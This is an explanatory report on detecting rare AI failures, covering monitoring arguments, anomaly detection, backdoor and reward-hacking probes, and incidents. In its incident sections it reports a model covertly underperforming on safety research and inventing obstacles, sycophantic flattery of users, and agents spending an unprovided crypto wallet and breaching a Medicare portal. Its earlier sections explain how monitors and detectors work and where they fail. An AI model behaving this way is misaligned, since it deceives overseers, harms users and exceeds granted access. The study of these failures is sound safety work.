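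Hierarchical summarisation can preserve information about a single case because it produces reports on individual users and lets reviewers read the original text. This also makes it more intrusive. Anthropic limits the method to its safety staff and applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the conversations. The method reduces how much people read by directing them to the few interactions most likely to matter, but users whose interactions are reviewed lose some privacy, including those who did nothing wrong.

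### How much monitoring can rule out

Companies rarely publish the detection rates of their live monitors, so outsiders have to judge the monitors from indirect evidence. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The argument relies partly on monitoring. A model that tried to do serious harm inside the company would probably have to try repeatedly, and Anthropic expects to detect at least one attempt and respond.

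Repetition makes detection much more likely if each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. A monitor that catches 30% of attempts would then catch at least one of ten about 97% of the time. But if it can't detect that kind of attempt at all, it will miss all ten. The benefit of repetition therefore depends on whether the monitor's misses are random or systematic, and past detections can't show which, because they include only attempts that the monitor caught.

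Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

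METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the review assesses the company's evidence but does not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR published it without redactions and says the company's feedback did not change its conclusions. The finding about the withheld examples is especially important because outsiders who see only the public version would tend to overrate the monitoring.

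The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited will weaken as models improve, so monitoring will matter more. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

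## Can a model's internal activity reveal unusual behaviour?

Most of the monitors described so far check what a model writes and does, but identical outputs can have different causes. Suppose a chatbot gives two patients the same correct diagnosis, one based on the symptoms and the other repeated from the patient's own guess. A grader that reads the two answers finds nothing wrong with either, but repeating patients' guesses will produce a wrong diagnosis when a patient guesses wrong. The difference may show up in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

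### The diamond in the vault

In 2022 Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to look for such differences. The Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what its internal computations already represent.) Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The prediction is the same whether the diamond stays where it is or a robber tampers with the cameras, so the owner can't tell from the prediction whether the diamond is safe.

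The proposed method has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appeared on camera because it really was in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's computation produces that prediction. For example, the model may represent a solid object that stays put and reflects light into the cameras.
3. When the model predicts in a new case that the diamond will appear, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If the prediction depends on a tampered camera, the solid object plays no part in it, and the method raises an alarm.

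Out-of-distribution detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing. A model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way, and it can also handle unusual inputs normally. The Center hopes the method would also catch a model that answers honestly during training but deliberately gives false answers after deployment.

A prediction usually has several possible reasons, and a few of the trusted cases may depend on bad ones. Suppose the diamond appears on camera in 95% of cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9% because the lock stopped a thief, and in 0.1% because of an unnoticed camera fault. The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but is confident that they account for less than 0.5% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of cases could therefore be the full set of good ones. The Center's cautious rule flags a new case if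 any such set fails to explain it. The first two reasons cover 99.9%, so the rule flags a case that depends on a camera fault. It doesn't flag a case that depends on the lock, because the other two reasons cover only 95.1%.

### Unusual does not mean harmful

The rule would also flag the lock stopping a thief if that had happened in only 0.2% of the trusted cases. If the trusted cases included no attempted thefts, a clever new defence would look as suspicious as a tampered camera. The Center concedes this problem. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, argued that it typically arises in the cases that matter, because people will often want an AI system to do things for unusual reasons.

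The Center has three replies. A system limited to familiar mechanisms could still do a lot of useful work. For many purposes, it is enough to flag unusual cases and examine them more closely. Finally, a second sensor could help separate good surprises from bad ones. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. If a new defence works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, whereas if a robber fakes both readings, they agree only because of the robber. The method could therefore trace the two readings back to their common cause and accept any case in which that cause is the diamond itself.

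The second reply is the most convincing for monitoring, where a false alarm leads to a review and doesn't block a good plan. It doesn't solve the base-rate problem, since unusual but harmless cases will far outnumber the harmful ones. The third reply is only a sketch, and the Center had mostly set it aside until it had worked out what counts as an explanation.

Harmful behaviour can also be common. The X-ray model that relied on chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung did so in most of its cases. If those cases were the trusted set, the drain would be part of the explanation of the model's normal behaviour, and the detector would not flag it.

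Nobody can yet run the full method on a large model. In 2022 the Center had no adequate definition of an explanation, and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. Experiments have therefore used simpler methods.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI ran the most thorough early tests. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions in two ways. If the prompt contained Alice or one of 15 similar names, the model was to answer as well as it could. If it contained Bob or one of 15 others, the model was to follow an unreliable rule of thumb, which is sometimes right. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

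Most of the detectors measured how far a case's activations were from the trusted ones, for example by Mahalanobis distance. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the model's activity were different. This is closer to the Center's idea because it concerns what caused the answer. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors, where 0.5 is chance.

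| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic and unreliably on other tasks. Some of Llama's poor results arose because it never properly learned to behave differently for Bob on the hemisphere and sentence tasks. It did learn to do so on the populations and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still did little better than chance on average. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found that Llama's activations for Alice and Bob were closer together than Mistral's, and called the results discouraging.

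Results varied more between tasks than between detectors. Results from Mahalanobis distance and another distance-based score correlated at 0.97, so running both would add very little. Attribution patching gave a more independent signal and occasionally did modestly better than chance where the distance-based scores failed. However, EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these mechanistic methods consistently beat the simpler ones.

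When Alice's and Bob's methods led to the same answer, Mahalanobis distance still separated them on Mistral with an AUROC of 0.83. A grader that saw only the answers could not have done this, so the result supports the idea that internal activity can reveal unusual behaviour. Part of the signal may come from the names, though. An earlier version of the test used only "Alice" and "Bob", and detection became much harder on many tasks when the researchers added more names.

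Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test cases as a group did better, and one averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Bob-like cases were common in those groups, so the gain probably doesn't extend to rare failures.

Among detectors limited to the trusted data, the best average AUROC on Mistral was 0.85. If the scores for normal and unusual cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 20% of unusual cases when it wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 72%.

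### Disturbing the weights

Detectors that read activations can also miss inputs that an attacker has designed to cause harmful behaviour while keeping the activations close to normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and on the new case. If the model handles two cases in the same way, each change should raise the loss on both or lower it on both.

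Suppose five changes shift the loss on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane by 2, −1, 3, 0 and −4 units. If they shift the loss on a new photograph by 1, −1, 2, 0 and −2, the correlation is 0.98, and the model probably recognises both aeroplanes from similar features. If they shift it by 1, 2, 0, −3 and 0, the correlation is zero, and the answer "aeroplane" may have some other cause. A new case has no known correct label, so the method calculates the loss as if the model's original answer were right. It then correlates the new case's shifts with those of each trusted example and combines the results into one anomaly score.

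Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears, such as a checkerboard pattern in the corner of a picture. On image classifiers, the method's average effectiveness rating across seven attacks and four datasets was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, even when the attacker had disguised the activations.

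These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but the tasks differ, and a planted trigger may be easier to detect than a fault that arises on its own. The theory behind the method assumes that the abnormal mechanism uses directions in the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary testing would probably reveal it. This assumption fits backdoors well but may not fit the deceptive model that worries the Center, because the Center expects that model's honest and dishonest answers to involve the same parts of the network. The evidence on other kinds of anomaly is preliminary. The method also requires running many altered copies of the model on each new case, which would be expensive for a service with billions of messages a day.

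### Probes for known behaviour

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to recognise one known behaviour. Its developer needs labelled examples of that behaviour, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection needs only examples of normal behaviour. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind works as follows:

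1. Collect prompts and label each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. Run them through the language model and save the activations from a middle layer, which give one list of numbers, x, for each token.
3. Give each token the score w·x, which multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. Average the scores over the prompt, add a constant, and convert the total into a probability.
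4. Adjust the weights and the constant until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.
5. Choose the threshold for an alarm on a separate set of prompts.

The language model computes the activations anyway, so live use adds only this small calculation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for another language model to grade the prompt. They compared many designs on prompts that differed from the training data and selected one for further study.

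| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 9% |
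| New jailbreaks missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The simple probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If 50 tokens of an attack score 10 each and every other token scores −1, the average in a prompt of 100 tokens is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length used in the tests, the average is almost exactly −1, which is what a prompt with no attack would score. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the prompt with the attack still scores 10.

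Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because harmless text has more chances to score highly by accident. One design that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

Better probe design helped much less with the new jailbreaks, in which another model had rewritten the attacks as stories. The selected probe missed 42% of them, and the simple one missed 48%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes also read only the user's request, so they would miss a harmful action the model took without being asked.

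Base rates limit probes, like any other detector. The selected probe would catch 91% of short attacks, but if one request in 100,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 770 would be real. A probe is therefore better suited to the first stage of a cascade. In the Gemini tests, sending the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes into public versions of Gemini.

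Probes can also target what a model does. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies agents that pass a test without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, compared a model's activations on simple examples to find a pattern that accompanies such cheating. It reports that probes for the pattern generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning missed. But by its count, three open models cheated in 50% to 96% of their attempts on three benchmarks, partly because it counted copying a memorised solution as cheating. Detecting such common behaviour is weak evidence that probes would detect behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts.

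A developer may have no examples of a rare failure to train a classifier on. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an attempt to detect harmful text without labels, by choosing individual neurons whose activity already indicated it. These neurons generally beat keyword searches but were usually less accurate than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

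### Turning activity into text

Even without labels, someone has to decide what a probe or a neuron should detect. A more open-ended approach translates activations into words that a person or another model can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool from Anthropic, which uses two copies of the language model. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the original activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

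Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although the model had not written that it suspected one. Detecting unstated suspicion addresses a problem with OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, where researchers could exclude only the tasks in which a model had stated its suspicion.

The training does not directly reward a description for being true. The first copy could write a false description that the second copy had learned to interpret correctly, which would mislead a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude with other methods. Such checks are practical when auditing a few surprising cases, but much harder when monitoring millions of interactions.

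Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that a modified version reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, mostly because it discards groups of activations that give poor readings.

These tools have become more important to Anthropic as its aims have changed. Its interpretability team used to concentrate on explaining neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts, but a complete explanation has proved difficult to reach. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

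Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative.

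## What have real incidents shown about the limits of detection?

Researchers usually test detectors on planted faults, benchmarks or old traffic. Real incidents add evidence about which failures got past a company's checks and what eventually exposed them.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

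OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released a sycophantic model update. Its automated tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it in its release process. It released the update because of the users' approval.

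OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff watching early usage and feedback could see a problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI trained the update using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and the A/B test also relied partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on a test of approval, and more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The failure was not rare, but the average looked good because it measured the wrong thing. The worst harm, however, probably fell on a small number of vulnerable people.

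### Faults in a small share of requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the software that runs its Claude models. The first began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

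Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted odd characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. The other sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late August, when it opened an investigation. It fixed the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic declared the incident resolved on 17 September in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025).

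Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. For example, a fault that cut accuracy from 90% to 60% on 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by 0.24 points. If a developer ran 1,000 test questions before the fault and 1,000 after it, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 1.3 points. Each test would need about 125,000 questions for the real drop to be twice as large as the typical chance shift. If the same fault affected 16% of requests, it would lower accuracy by 4.8 points, which tests of 1,000 questions would usually reveal.

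Even a very large test would have found nothing if it ran only on healthy servers. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

The 0.8% figure also understates how many people the fault reached. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A user whose first request was misrouted was likely to have later ones misrouted too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

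Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. So did the word-dropping fault, which was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of its weekly users showed signs of a mental-health emergency and what percentage showed signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

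| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding their numbers would count some people more than once. The numbers also measure people in possible distress, not bad answers. Still, they show how many people a failure in such conversations could reach, even though a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about one with signs of psychosis or mania.

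Small classifier errors can change these estimates a lot because the shares are small. If OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 0.03% of users and missed no real cases, the true share for psychosis or mania would be about 0.04%, or 320,000 people. If it also missed half of the real cases, the share would be about 0.08%, or 640,000 people. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

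OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on conversations it had chosen as likely to draw out bad answers. On those about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, its automated grader rated 92% of the updated version's answers as acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version. These rates don't describe ordinary traffic, but they show that a widely used model had a serious weakness that would barely affect its general scores. What counts as a bad answer is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

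OpenAI already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to them only with this update, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. This may be partly because people's use of ChatGPT changed. In its account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI says that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier.

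### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

Waymo had a strong average safety record when its cars began driving past stopped school buses in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. None of the bus incidents covered by Waymo's later recall caused a collision, so they could not have appeared in crash statistics.

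Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Its cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

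Waymo released the software broadly in mid-September, and its own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks after that first case. By then Waymo had received 12 citations for the behaviour.

People outside Waymo noticed its cars driving around stopped school buses. A news report showed one doing so in Atlanta, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened an investigation on 17 October, citing only that report. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the regulator judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district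 to review footage from its own buses, and it found 20 violations since August. Education Week (2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by late January.

At two million miles a week, the 12 citations amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. That would be easy to miss in general test driving, even though the cars were breaking a rule that protects children.

The software fix did not end the problem, because it could not prevent errors by the human assistants who were supposed to provide a safeguard. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.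 Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the assistant's mistake was hardly unusual for a person.

NHTSA opened a second inquiry in November 2026, into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The timing alone doesn't show that the fix failed. About nine weeks passed between the faulty software's broad release and the end of the repair, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the new inquiry. If reports came in steadily, a fix that prevented 70% of incidents would still leave slightly more incidents after the repair than before. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After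 the Software Fix* (2026).

### Agents that OpenAI caught months later

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions. Forlini (2026) counts 19 by mid-October in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI typically learned of them or disclosed them months later. In one case from 26 June, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

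The best-documented case involves OpenAI models that accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, as the company acknowledges in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One model reached non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents did not access individuals' medical records.

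Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August, while searching old training and evaluation records after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an agency's public inbox. Staff read the email the next day, but the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, detection took about two months and disclosure almost four weeks. OpenAI concedes that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

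Ordinary scoring offered little protection in these cases. When an agent bypassed access controls to download hospital data from a government website, the automated grader of its research task marked some answers wrong and others correct. Such a score measures whether the agent got the answer, so an agent that breaks a rule to get it can still score well. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluation traffic and all its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), some of which was evidently unmonitored before.

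### Work that was quietly worse

A failure can also be impossible to see in any single record. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the first description and about 16% under the second. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

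OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Even with the more favourable description, Astra left about 84% of the items incomplete, so a monitor had little reason to flag any single unfinished item. Detecting the pattern requires comparing many attempts. If the items were independent, a tester would need about 490 under each description for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 10% and 16%. Items within one task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real number is probably higher.

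The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It associates the drop with Astra's ethical doubts, and says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks, Astra drew fewer than half as many serious flags as its predecessor. A model can therefore draw few flags and still have a fault that monitors are bad at detecting.

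### Pooling incidents

Incident reporting can reveal a pattern too rare for any one operator to notice. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same program, and each encounters a dangerous error once every ten years on average. A given hospital has about a one in 6,500 chance of seeing at least three cases in a year. Together the hospitals average five cases a year, so a regulator that learns of every case has an 88% chance of seeing at least three. If hospitals report only one case in ten, that chance falls to 1.4%.

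The school-bus case worked partly this way, though by accident. Austin's school district had the evidence on its own cameras but only began looking for it after news from Atlanta.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, generally within 15 days. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the Act's requirements for these systems.

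If an AI system is also a medical device, the Act mostly leaves injury reporting to older device rules. EU manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone dies or unexpectedly suffers a serious decline in health. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. In the United States, manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it recurred.

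The US rule on malfunctions is especially useful for tail failures because it applies even when no one has been hurt. By contrast, the US reporting order for driverless cars covers crashes, so it doesn't apply when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. A five-day limit could have cut most of the four weeks OpenAI took to tell Australia, but it could not have shortened the two months OpenAI took to find the breach. Many of the failures described above would probably not count as serious incidents. Anthropic's faults, for example, made answers worse, but worse answers rarely cause serious harm that anyone can trace to a particular one.

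Under-reporting is a long-standing problem in medicine. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the regulator, though US law did not yet require hospitals to report them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Nobody has a comparable figure for general-purpose AI, because calculating one would require an independent count of the failures.

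Public databases partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach alongside a consultancy's report to the government that contained invented references. These databases can help investigators find similar cases, but they depend on someone noticing a failure and making it public.

### Methods that might have worked

The last column of this table is inference, and it benefits from hindsight.

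| Incident | Time before the company recognised it | Method that might have found it sooner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | About 3 days | A test for sycophancy before release |
| Claude's routing fault | 3 to 4 weeks | Separate quality scores for each group of servers |
| Waymo and school buses | 2 to 6 weeks after broad release | Simulated school-bus stops before each release |
| Medicare portal | About 2 months | Monitoring of all training and evaluation traffic |

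OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before it released the update, so it could have tested for it. Replaying recent conversations might also have revealed the sycophancy, because it was common. But this would have required either a grader that was looking for it or an open-ended audit that recognised it, as OpenAI's audit later recognised calculator hacking.

Replaying requests on a test server would probably have missed Claude's routing fault, because the same model would have given normal answers there. The fault depended on which servers handled a request, so Anthropic could have looked for it by scoring each group of servers separately, provided it recorded which group handled each request. A simple rule that flags unexpected scripts would have been enough to catch the stray Thai characters, and Anthropic has added such a check.

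Simulating school bus stops would have made a rare situation common in Waymo's tests, which is the idea behind importance sampling. An anomaly score would probably have been less useful, because a stopped school bus is a familiar sight and the error was in how the software responded to it. The January case would also have required testing the remote assistants.

It is less certain that monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the traffic involved, and the inconsistent grading of the hospital-data case suggests that they might have missed the breach even if they had. If OpenAI had repeated the matched comparison throughout training, it could have found earlier that Astra's safety work was weaker.

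### The incidents nobody found

Known incidents are a biased sample of failures because they exclude the undetected ones. Suppose half of all failures are visible to users and half are hidden, and companies discover 90% of the visible ones and 10% of the hidden ones. Visible failures would then make up 90% of known incidents, and user complaints would look like a much better detector than they are. When OpenAI had AI models review ChatGPT conversations, it did find some problems that users apparently could not perceive.

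The way investigators search also biases what they find. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back to old records after another incident. Investigators who start from a known case tend to find more cases like it, and they are less likely to search for a failure unlike any they already know about.

Delays in detection also distort trends. Most of the cases on OpenAI's October list are from May and June, but OpenAI often needed two or three months to find a case. Few cases from August or September would have been on the list by October, even if agents were misbehaving as often as before. OpenAI did tighten its controls after July, so some of the apparent fall may be real.

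Incident counts also depend on how much companies disclose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that relies mostly on public reports, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's safety documents, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Ranking companies by these counts would penalise the one that published the most. The collection does not rule out much more severe incidents that companies withheld or failed to detect.

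An operator can estimate some of what it misses by comparing two independent records. Suppose cameras on school buses capture 20 violations and a car company's monitoring captures 12, of which eight also appear on the cameras. The monitoring caught eight of the cameras' 20 violations, or 40%. If its 12 violations are also 40% of all violations, the total is about 30. The two records together contain 24 different violations, so about six are in neither. The estimate is too low if both records tend to miss the same violations, and it leaves out violations that neither could ever capture.
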